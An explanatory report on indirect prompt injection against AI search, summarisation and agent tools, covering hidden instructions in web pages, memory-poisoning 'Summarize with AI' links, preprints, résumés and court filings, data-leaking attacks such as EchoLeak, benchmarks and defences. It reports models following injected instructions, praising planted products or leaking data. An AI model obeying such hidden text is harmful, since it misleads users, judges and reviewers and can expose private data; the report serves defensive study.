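A model may not follow an instruction injected into a page. To test this, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 different injections from their collection. They supplied each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read each response to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of writing the summary.

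| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three small models complied most often, following 8% of the instructions when they received plain text. The larger open models and the two closed commercial ones averaged between 2.4% and 3.4% on the same input. Across all models, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

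The researchers think structure helps a model tell where text came from. In HTML, the café's sentence would appear in a comment or inside an element with white lettering, which suggests that it isn't part of the menu. Plain text removes those clues. But the lowest rates are partly misleading, because HTML and raw responses are long and some models ran out of room before answering. Snapshots caused few such failures, so they are better evidence that structure helps, though some of their improvement may have come from leaving out text that a browser never shows.

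The plain-text rate could be too low because some of those trials may have contained no instruction to follow. Stripping a page down to its text removes anything that was only in a header or a code comment.

Some models pointed out the injection in their answers. The closed models did so in 25.1% of trials and the small ones in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and still followed it, for example by warning about the page while switching to German as instructed.

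These figures suggest a low risk for someone summarising ordinary web pages. If a tool read random pages from the crawl as plain text and followed 3.9% of the injections it met, it would follow one about every three million pages. This estimate is very rough because the trials sampled different instructions rather than typical pages. It is also a poor guide to the risk from instructions written for a particular tool, since most of those on the web are crude. The next section covers such purpose-built attacks, which are a better test of what a determined attacker could do.

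### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Some AI assistants save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style or details of a long project, and add them to the context of later conversations. Companies have begun trying to insert advertising into these notes, a practice that Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning.

In the Norholm example, the rival boat operator could put a "Summarize with AI" button below an article about island travel. The button is a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarise the article and an instruction to remember the operator as a trusted source on island travel. The reader gets a normal summary. If the assistant saves the instruction to memory, it may favour the operator when the same person asks a month later how to reach Norholm.

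The café's hidden sentence reaches the model in a retrieved page, which a developer can at least label as outside material. The button's prompt arrives as the user's own message, so it doesn't get that label. Once the request is saved to memory, it looks like a preference the user chose to record. It can then affect conversations on other subjects, even when the page that started it is no longer in the context.

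Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Anyone can copy the method, because the buttons can be made with free code and website plugins, which are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

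Those 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any later answer changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. But the review covered only links that passed through email, so many more companies may have such buttons on their websites.

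The companies' motives were commercial, but a biased note can do more harm than an ordinary advertisement because the user may not know it exists. Some of the prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice. Microsoft also notes that many of the sites have comment sections. An assistant that had saved a site as authoritative might give too much weight to comments there, including any that contain another injection.

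Users can check for this more easily than for hidden text on a page. Hovering over the button shows the link's full address, including the prompt, and most assistants have a settings page where people can read and delete saved memories. But someone who got a good summary has little reason to check.

### Papers addressed to AI reviewers

Authors sometimes hide instructions in documents that a professional has to judge. The reader will probably process the whole document, so it doesn't have to rank well in a search.

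In 2025, journalists found hidden instructions in preprints, which are research papers posted online before formal review. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported 17 such papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Nature separately found 18, all in computer science, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Researchers in that field review one another's papers for conferences and journals, and some had evidently begun using language models to do it.

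Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 hidden prompts and sorted them by type of instruction. Ten were requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites, but the true number could be higher, because an author could include a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper.

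Some people defended the hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Teachers do something similar when they hide a request for an odd word, such as "banana", in an essay assignment. Lin argues that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by requesting a review of a completely different paper. The preprints instead contained requests for praise, many in almost identical wording, so some authors may have copied the text from colleagues without much thought.

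Evidence that the hidden text worked is mixed. Collu and colleagues tested one of these requests in *Publish to Perish* (2025). The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to. It gave a positive review both with and without the hidden text, so the test couldn't show any effect. In Lin's trial, hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

Lin also cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The text told the model which strengths to stress and how to play down the weaknesses. That probably explains much of the difference, since simply asking for a positive review adds little when a model already reviews generously. The three preprints with outlines used instructions closer to those in Ye's study.

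### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants use similar methods, though few of them write instructions, according to the largest count. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software looked for text invisible to a person, and a language model then judged whether someone had hidden it on purpose. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

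More than 90% of these contained only hidden skills, job requirements or other professional details. Such résumés are closer to planted content than to indirect prompt injection, although Zhang and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both. Based on the shares they report, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

The recruiter's tool in David C's example would be vulnerable to either kind, but hidden keywords also work on older software that only matches words. From late 2019 to 2023, before AI screening was common, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in hireEZ's longer-running dataset contained hidden text. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect it fell because applicants have grown more worried about being caught. They had no data on hiring decisions, so they couldn't tell whether the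 hidden text had helped anyone get an interview.

### A court filing with two readers

In 2025, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether, if courts used AI to summarise legal papers, the software might sometimes process one document while the judge read another. He called the article a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

A year later, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, filed a motion containing instructions to AI systems in white, 3-point type. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the instructions were for any model reading the motion to agree with it and to work towards reversing a clerk's earlier ruling against him. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

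The judge, Walter Spader, noticed the strange blank space while working through the case on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. The plaintiff then hid more messages, including one on the morning of the hearing that said he hoped nobody could see it. He told the judge that the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke.

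Spader rejected the audit explanation. His court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text hadn't affected any ruling, but he still treated the attempt as misconduct. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes his reasoning at length. Each side in a lawsuit is entitled to see and answer what the other side tells the court, and hidden text is a private message to whoever decides the case, or to the software they rely on. The plaintiff could have addressed AI systems in text that everyone could read.

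Connecticut's court rules already required people to verify AI-generated material before filing it, but Spader noted that this requirement doesn't cover someone who corrupts the input to another person's tool. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's authority over its proceedings. On August 6, 2026, he withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and ordered him to submit everything on paper. The plaintiff could still continue his case and use AI to prepare it.

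Spader had no American decision to follow, so looked to one from a Brazilian labour court earlier that year. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), two lawyers had hidden instructions in white text for the court's AI tools to review their petition but not challenge it. The court fined them about $16,000, and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's AI had flagged the text.

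A judge reading on paper caught one attempt and software caught the other, so neither case shows that AI tools are always worse than people at spotting hidden instructions. But software won't reliably catch every attempt. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) describes tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden instructions and others didn't. The opposing lawyers in Connecticut could also have been affected if they had read only an AI summary of the motion, because they would never have seen the blank space that made Spader suspicious.

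### When a tool can read private data or take actions

A summarisation tool that can only write text can mislead its user, which is serious when the user is a judge or a recruiter. A tool that can also open a mailbox, fill in forms or spend money can do more damage. Unit 42 rates injections by the harm the attacker intends, because it had little evidence about which attacks succeed. Nonsense output is low severity, a biased hiring assessment is medium, scams and unauthorised payments are high, and destroying data or compromising a whole system is critical.

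Hidden instructions can make a tool leak private data only if the tool reads text from an outsider, has access to something confidential and can send information out. An ordinary search tool meets the first condition all the time. An AI browser, which opens pages and clicks on things for its user, often meets all three, because the user is already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank.

Suppose such a browser is comparing ferry times when it reaches a page with a hidden instruction. The instruction could direct it to open the user's email, copy a booking reference and enter it on another site. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because each website treats the browser's requests as the user's own. Even a browser that can't submit forms may be able to leak data by requesting a web address that contains the data, since the server at that address records the request.

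Researchers have demonstrated attacks on real products. Khodayari and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Chaikin and Sahib on an indirect prompt injection weakness in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. They also cite *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a "zero-click" attack (one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything) on a working AI product. Walsh describes a demonstration in which a calendar invitation led an AI assistant to operate the windows and boiler in a real apartment.

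Such attacks still seem rare on public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to obtain secrets or a developer's instructions, and Google's few examples of data theft were unsophisticated. But both scans used public archives, so they didn't cover private email, calendar invitations or most social media, where an attacker can choose the victim. The 5,200 trials didn't measure this kind of harm either, because they tested whether an injection changed a summary, not what a tool with access to accounts would do next.

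## Testing and defending against injected instructions

To measure how well a tool resists instructions written specifically to hijack it, researchers and AI companies write hostile pages themselves.

### How a test works

A tester starts with a user's task, such as finding the time of the last Norholm ferry, and a page that contains the answer. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into the page, perhaps to recommend the ferry's café, then runs the tool and checks whether it followed the inserted instruction.

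A test's result depends heavily on how the tester defines success. If an injected instruction tells the tool to recommend a café and the answer only mentions it, the attack succeeds under a loose definition but not a strict one. When a tool can take actions, the tester also has to decide whether the attack succeeds once the tool starts the attacker's task or only if it finishes. Testers can remove most of the doubt by injecting an instruction to add a random code to the answer, though a real attacker would rarely want that.

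The tester also needs a clean run, which repeats the tasks on unaltered pages with and without the defence. Otherwise, a tool that refused to read any web page would get a perfect score. Suppose a tool answers 90 of 100 questions correctly from clean pages and follows 30 of 100 injected instructions. A defence that cuts the 30 to 2 is probably worth having if the tool still answers 88 questions correctly, but not if it answers only 50. It's also worth checking whether the tool completes the user's task on the altered pages, because it can ignore the café's instruction and still fail to give the ferry time.

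### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared collection of such tests. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, compare several, including these five:

| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text appears | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Text supplied with an ordinary task | 250 attacker goals in five scenarios | Whether a model follows instructions in material it should only read |
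| InjecAgent | Simulated output from a tool | 1,054 cases, with 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools | Whether an agent uses a tool as the attacker wants |
| AgentDojo | Simulated tool output during a longer task | 97 tasks and 629 security cases | Whether an agent does the user's task, the attacker's or both |
| WASP | Mock websites | Tasks that require clicking and typing | Whether an injection diverts an agent's actions in a browser |
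| LLMail-Inject | A mock email inbox | 208,095 attacks from 839 participants | Which emails can hijack an email assistant |

BIPIA is the benchmark closest to ordinary summarisation. WASP shows why the definition of success matters. Its attackers at least partly succeeded in most trials, even against leading models of the time, but partial success means that the injection diverted the agent, which may not have completed what the attacker wanted.

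*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that InjecAgent and AgentDojo both begin after the hostile text has reached the agent, so their scores don't account for the chance that a search tool would never retrieve the page containing it.

BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo date from 2023 and 2024, and their original scores are for models that few people still use. New results on these benchmarks can also mislead, because the test strings are public and developers can train models to resist those specific strings.

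*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that save a note to an assistant's memory are one such attack. A tester who opens a fresh conversation for every trial would never see the note change a later answer.

### Inserting test strings into real pages

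Many companies let their browsing agents open only sites on an approved list. Most benchmarks put their hostile pages on other sites, so they can't test such an agent without adding those sites to its list, which would change the set-up being tested. Approved sites aren't always safe, though, because outsiders may be able to post a comment, edit a wiki page or supply a widget.

IPI-proxy, a free tool released in May 2026, gets around this by altering approved pages on their way to the agent. The agent's requests go through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the web. The proxy forwards each request unchanged, inserts a test instruction into the page that comes back, and passes the altered copy to the agent. The website itself doesn't change, so its other visitors see the normal page.

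The proxy has a library of 820 test strings from six published collections. It can hide a string in a code comment or an invisible element, or work it into a plausible paragraph, and insert the result at any of six places in the page. Testing these combinations, of which there are up to 14,760, can show a company, for example, that its agent ignores comments in the code but follows a sentence in the footer. Many of the strings tell the agent to send data to an outside address. In the test, that address belongs to a tracker, which records every request it receives.

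Unlike tests on fixed pages, this method includes the menus, clutter and odd formatting of the sites an agent visits, and it tests the agent with its normal restrictions in place. But live pages change, so two runs a month apart may not be comparable. The tracker also detects only attacks that make the agent contact it. If an instruction merely led the agent to recommend the café, someone would have to read the answer to find out. And an outsider who can only post comments couldn't write in some of the six positions, such as the page's header section. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues describe the tool but report no attack success rates for any agent, so for now the value of their work is in the method.

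### A small test of twelve consumer assistants

In June 2026, the online marketing publication Search Engine World tested twelve assistants in their ordinary chat interfaces for *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*. The testers invented a brand of wireless earbuds and wrote a fake review page for it. They placed text far off the screen instructing any AI assistant to call the earbuds the best available and to end its reply with a code. Each assistant got a separate copy of the page with a different code and was asked what a buyer should know. The testers used the server's records to see which assistants had fetched the page.

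Nine of the twelve tools fetched the page with the injected instruction. Mistral followed the instruction word for word, including the code. Claude, Grok and Kimi refused and warned the user about the page. Gemini, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE didn't follow it either. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI never fetched the page, so the useful result is that one in nine tools followed the instruction.

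The page also contained a visible false claim that the battery stops holding a charge after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the claim, four as fact and four with a warning that the evidence was thin. Gemini, Qwen and ERNIE repeated it even though they had resisted the hidden instruction, which suggests that a defence against injection does little against planted false claims.

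This was a very small test, with one page and one question, and eleven of the assistants had only a single run. One success in nine trials is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to nearly 50%, and Mistral might have ignored the same instruction on a second try. The testers made the instruction obvious on purpose, so a subtler one might have fooled more assistants.

### Results in developers' system cards

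Much larger tests appear in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses attacks from GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests, including one on search, because recent models score close to the maximum on them.

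However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the high score may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker's methods. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same generation, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so attacks on it succeeded nearly 14 times as often as on Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

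Anthropic has published results for repeated attempts, which matter because an attacker can often try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, so the attempts weren't independent, and in some scenarios the attack probably fails however often it is repeated. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

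| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
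| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |

Each company has made real progress, but the rows can't be used to rank the companies because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting differ. The Gray Swan benchmark is a better basis for comparison, since an outside security company runs it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and US, describe the public competition behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. If that is the Gray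 Swan benchmark, Mythos 5.1's rate should be below Opus 5's 2.0%.

The table doesn't include Google. When Anthropic released the Opus 4.6 system card, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such figures. By that account, Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, had no comparable public result at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026, so the table doesn't show how their current products perform.

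### Screening pages before the model reads them

A tool can defend against injected instructions at several points between retrieval and action. The earliest is just after retrieval, when it can keep a suspicious page out of the context. Fixed tests underestimate how well attackers do when they adapt to a defence.

SearchInject, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google and Harvard, is a filter of this kind. It takes the top 100 candidates for a query and gives each one three scores: $r$ for relevance, $a$ for signs of search spam and $i$ for how much the text reads like an instruction. Signs of spam include a title stuffed with the query's words and passages copied from another page. The filter combines the scores into one risk score:

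$$s=\sigma\left(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4\,ar+\beta_5\,ir\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The filter learns $b$ and the weights $\beta$ from examples. The products $ar$ and $ir$ let it weight the same warning signs differently on a page that ranks well. It then goes down the list, skipping any page whose risk score is above a threshold, until it has ten pages.

Zhou and colleagues chose the filter threshold that caught the most hostile pages while withholding no more than 0.5% of clean candidates in a calibration set. They then ran 300 queries on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, building hostile pages in four ways, which gave 1,200 cases. They measured exposure, the share of cases in which the hostile page was among the ten that reached the context. With BM25 ranking, the filter reduced exposure from 0.9408 to 0.1583. Reductions were similar with two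 other ranking methods, but neither was a modern embedding model. The filter hardly affected the ranking of clean documents, lowering a standard quality score from 0.6602 to 0.6584.

Combining the scores seems to help. A filter using only the signs of spam reduced exposure about as much as the combined filter, but it damaged the ranking of clean documents far more. A filter using only the instruction score left average exposure at 0.42. The comparison is rough because the filters withheld different shares of clean pages.

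The filter had the most trouble with instructions that read like ordinary requests. With one ranking method, half of the pages containing question-like requests about sentiment still reached the context. The test also used the same four types of hostile page as the filter's development, and the text of the pages stayed fixed.

Lower exposure doesn't necessarily mean fewer hijacked answers. When the researchers gave 104 of the hostile cases to two small models, they couldn't confirm any hijacking even without the filter, so the experiment couldn't show whether the filter protects users. Four of the cases were impossible to judge because the injected instruction was too vague, which is again the problem of defining a successful attack.

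### Why a 0.5% error rate can be too high

A 0.5% limit on wrongly withheld pages sounds strict, but clean pages vastly outnumber injected ones. Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 injected pages among 1.2 billion. Suppose SearchInject's rates held across that whole crawl. The filter would withhold

$$0.005\times(1{,}200{,}000{,}000-9{,}676)\approx 6{,}000{,}000$$

clean pages. The fall in exposure under BM25 is a relative reduction of about 83%, so it would stop

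$$9{,}676\times\left(1-\frac{0.1583}{0.9408}\right)\approx 8{,}000$$

injected ones. For every injected page it stopped, it would withhold about 745 clean pages. The filter also went over the 0.5% limit in the final test, withholding 0.59% of clean candidates under BM25. At that rate, it would withhold about 7.1 million clean pages.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of pages contain injections, and the filter stops a share $d$ of those and withholds a share $f$ of clean pages, then the share of withheld pages that really contain an injection is

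$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

With $d=0.83$ and $f=0.005$, the answer depends mostly on how common injections are:

| Share of pages with an injection | Share of withheld pages with an injection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000, as in the crawl | 0.13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |

If pages with injected instructions are as rare as they were in the crawl, the filter could withhold no more than about one in every 149,000 clean pages for even half of the pages it withholds to contain injected instructions.

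This calculation goes beyond what the evidence supports in several ways. SearchInject's error rates count each appearance of a document in the results for a query, so a page that appears for ten queries counts ten times. The 6 million clean pages wouldn't disappear from the tool, because a page withheld for one query could still appear for another. The 83% comes from pages designed to rank well for known queries, while many real injections are in parts of a page that a text-based filter may never process. The crawl count is also a lower bound.

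The most important assumption is that injections are as rare in the pages a tool retrieves as they are on the web as a whole. An attacker who wants to influence one topic will write pages to match queries about it, so the lower rows of the table could be more accurate for those queries. For most other queries, nearly every alarm would be false.

An operator therefore shouldn't use such a filter to delete pages from its index or to accuse their owners of an attack. Wrongly skipping a page for one answer does much less harm. If errors were equally likely at every rank, about one answer in twenty would lose one of its ten pages, and the next candidate would usually be nearly as good. The loss matters more for a question like the one about the Norholm ferry, which only one page may answer. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a low average error rate can hide repeated errors against a single publisher,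 so operators should monitor errors by source.

The tool could also send withheld pages to a slower check. If that check rejected 1% of clean pages and its mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, the number of clean pages withheld would fall from 6 million to 60,000. Even then, the tool would lose more than seven clean pages for each injected page it stopped.

### Marking off untrusted text

Once a page is in the context, the developer can try to show the model which words are only data. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues list three ways that Microsoft's Spotlighting does this: delimiting, datamarking and encoding. Delimiting puts markers before and after the retrieved text. Datamarking inserts a marker throughout the text, so a ferry passage might become "Cycles^travel^free^with^every^foot^passenger", and the developer instructs the model never to obey text in that form. Encoding rewrites the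 passage in a code the model can read but that looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

These methods need no retraining, so they suit a company that rents its model from someone else. Datamarking has an advantage over delimiters because it puts a marker beside every untrusted word, and an attacker can't end the marked section early by imitating the closing marker. But the markers work only if the model follows the developer's rule about them. Encoding also relies on the model decoding the passage correctly, and a decoding mistake could cause an error in the answer even when there is no attack.

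### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

A developer with access to the model can train it to ignore instructions in outside text. StruQ separates each input into a prompt and data, using special markers that outside text can't contain. It then trains the model on examples where the data includes an injected instruction and the correct response answers only the prompt. In the ferry case, the model would learn to give the departure time and leave out the café.

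SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses. For an input $x$ containing an injection, it supplies a good response $y_w$, which does the user's task, and a bad one $y_l$, which follows the injected instruction. A common method for learning from such pairs minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $p_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training responds to changes from the original. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to the original model. SecAlign's pairs include a bad response for the model to avoid, which StruQ's examples lack.

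OpenAI's training with GPT-Red follows a similar principle but uses an automated attacker that keeps producing new examples. This kind of training probably explains much of the recent improvement in the system cards. It makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but can't guarantee that it will ignore the next one. The training also has to preserve useful behaviour, because if someone asks a tool to follow the recipe on a page, the tool needs to treat the page's instructions as relevant.

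### Limiting what the tool may do

The remaining defences are designed to limit the damage when an injection gets through. In a plan-then-execute design, the tool chooses its actions before it reads any outside text. If the plan is to open three ferry timetables and write a table comparing them, an instruction hidden in a timetable can't make the tool open the user's email as well. In a dual-model design, one model can use tools but never reads untrusted pages, while another reads the pages but has no tools. The second model might pass back a departure time, which the first can put in the answer without treating it as a command.

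Chen, Toyoda and colleagues also describe CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and what the tool may do with it. A rule could let the tool show a booking reference to the user but never send it to another website. Because ordinary software enforces the rule, CaMeL can give provable guarantees on AgentDojo's tasks, which training alone can't. Other systems check each action as it comes up. Task Shield, for instance, checks whether an action serves the task the user authorised.

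Such limits have to cover everything that can carry data out. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single email got past a filter for injected instructions and made the assistant send out company data through images and links that the software fetched automatically.

Strict limits also make a tool less useful. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't easily respond when the first timetable shows that the ferry is cancelled and links to a replacement service. Limits on actions also do little to protect a search tool that only writes answers, because the café's hidden sentence can get the café into a summary without any access to email or payments.

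## How summaries mislead users without an attacker

An AI search tool that resisted every planted page and hidden instruction would still make mistakes with legitimate pages. It might answer the question about the Norholm ferry from last year's timetable, or give the rules of a different ferry. Errors that arise at different stages need different remedies. Better ranking, for example, doesn't help when the model has the right page but gives an answer that contradicts it.

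### The right page is missing or out of date

Google's AI Overview gave 1987 when asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported it the next day. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the overview linked to three other pages. The first was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs of a visit, with no opening date. The second, a travel blog, was inexact about the date, and the third, Wikipedia's page, gave both 1986 and 1987.

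The newspaper report would have settled the matter, but a report from 1986 may be hard to find online, while there are many travel pages about the museum. If the three linked pages were all the model had, it chose between two years on very little evidence and didn't mention this in its answer.

The wrestler Hulk Hogan died in July 2025. Late that year, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were "no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased", above a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

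Although Punwasi could see the article, the model may never have received it, because the tool searches with its own rewritten queries. The model could have been working from pages written before July, or from training that ended before Hogan died. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google shows the links but not the full context behind an answer.

Old pages are a problem for retrieval because neither BM25 nor cosine similarity uses a page's date. A ferry timetable from 2019 can match a question about the last boat as well as this year's does. Search engines can favour recent pages, but that would worsen results for questions like the one about Marley's museum, where the best evidence is forty years old.

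### Two people or companies become one

In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It linked the publisher to subscription traps, frequent name changes and unexpected bills, based on phone calls that never took place, for services such as business listings, and it advised customers on what to do. The city's regional court found that the overview had confused the publisher with unrelated companies (LG München I, 2026). The first source listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning didn't mention the publisher.

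Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a similar mix-up in AI Mode. A search for a doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work returned a detailed answer that attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former university professor.

Retrieval makes this kind of error likely. When someone searches for a company's name plus "scam" and that company has no scandal, the passages that best match "scam" will be about other companies. Splitting pages into passages adds to the risk, because a passage about "the company" or "the professor" may be separated from the sentence that gives the name. The model then receives one party's name alongside another party's misconduct, and the user's query already links the two.

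A list of links could have included the same pages, but each would have had its own headline, and a reader could have seen that the warning was about somebody else. The overview removed that clue. A fact-checker may also struggle to catch the error, because the cited page does describe a company that bills people for services based on imaginary phone calls, and only the name in the overview is wrong.

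### The model contradicts a page it links to

The Star reports that when Google's AI Overview was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it answered that there was no record of his induction and linked to the Hall of Fame's website. That website lists him among 165 inductees since 1998.

The tool had clearly found the right site, but it may not have retrieved the right part of it. Tools retrieve passages, and a list of 165 people may fill several. Although one passage containing Ma's name would confirm that he is on the list, the model would need the whole list to rule him out. If it received only part of the list, it might have concluded that he wasn't on it because his name was missing from that part. Alternatively, the model may have received his name and overlooked it.

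The Hogan answer was also a denial. Readers have good reason to distrust a summary that says nothing was found, especially when it links to a page that could answer the question. Other kinds of answers can contradict their sources too. Xu and colleagues found that 4.1% of the atomic claims they checked conflicted with the cited pages.

### A needed qualification disappears

In January 2026, after an investigation by The Guardian, Google removed AI Overviews from some searches about the normal range for liver blood tests. The overviews had listed figures without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared their results with those figures and wrongly concluded that they were healthy.

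A summary can mislead by leaving out a caveat, even when every figure in it appears on the cited page. A source often gives a number in one paragraph and explains who it applies to in the next. The paragraph with the number matches the question better, so the tool may retrieve only that one. Even with both paragraphs in its context, a model writing a short answer has to leave something out, and it may drop the caveat as the least important part.

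Apple ran into the problem of extreme brevity earlier, with AI summaries that condensed several phone notifications into a line or two. These summaries involved no search or ranking. In December 2024, one summary of BBC News notifications included the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. The claim appeared under the BBC's name, so a reader who trusted the BBC had no particular reason to doubt it. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

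### The answer accepts the question's premise

The wording of a query can bring in the wrong pages and the wrong assumptions. Ramsay (2026) reports in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam studied this with two conspiracy theories. One holds that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a programme to change the weather or climate. The other holds that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea about living close to shops and services, are a plot to monitor and control residents.

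The researchers took queries from online forums and Google Trends. Some were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and others had wording that suggested belief, such as "15 minute city segregation". For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google's results and compared the AI Overviews, the pages the Overviews linked to and the ordinary results.

Loaded queries produced noticeably different overviews, especially on lesser-known claims. Most of these overviews still rejected the conspiracy theory, but often only by calling it misinformation, without giving an argument. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", the overview treated "control" as a focus of critics' backlash.

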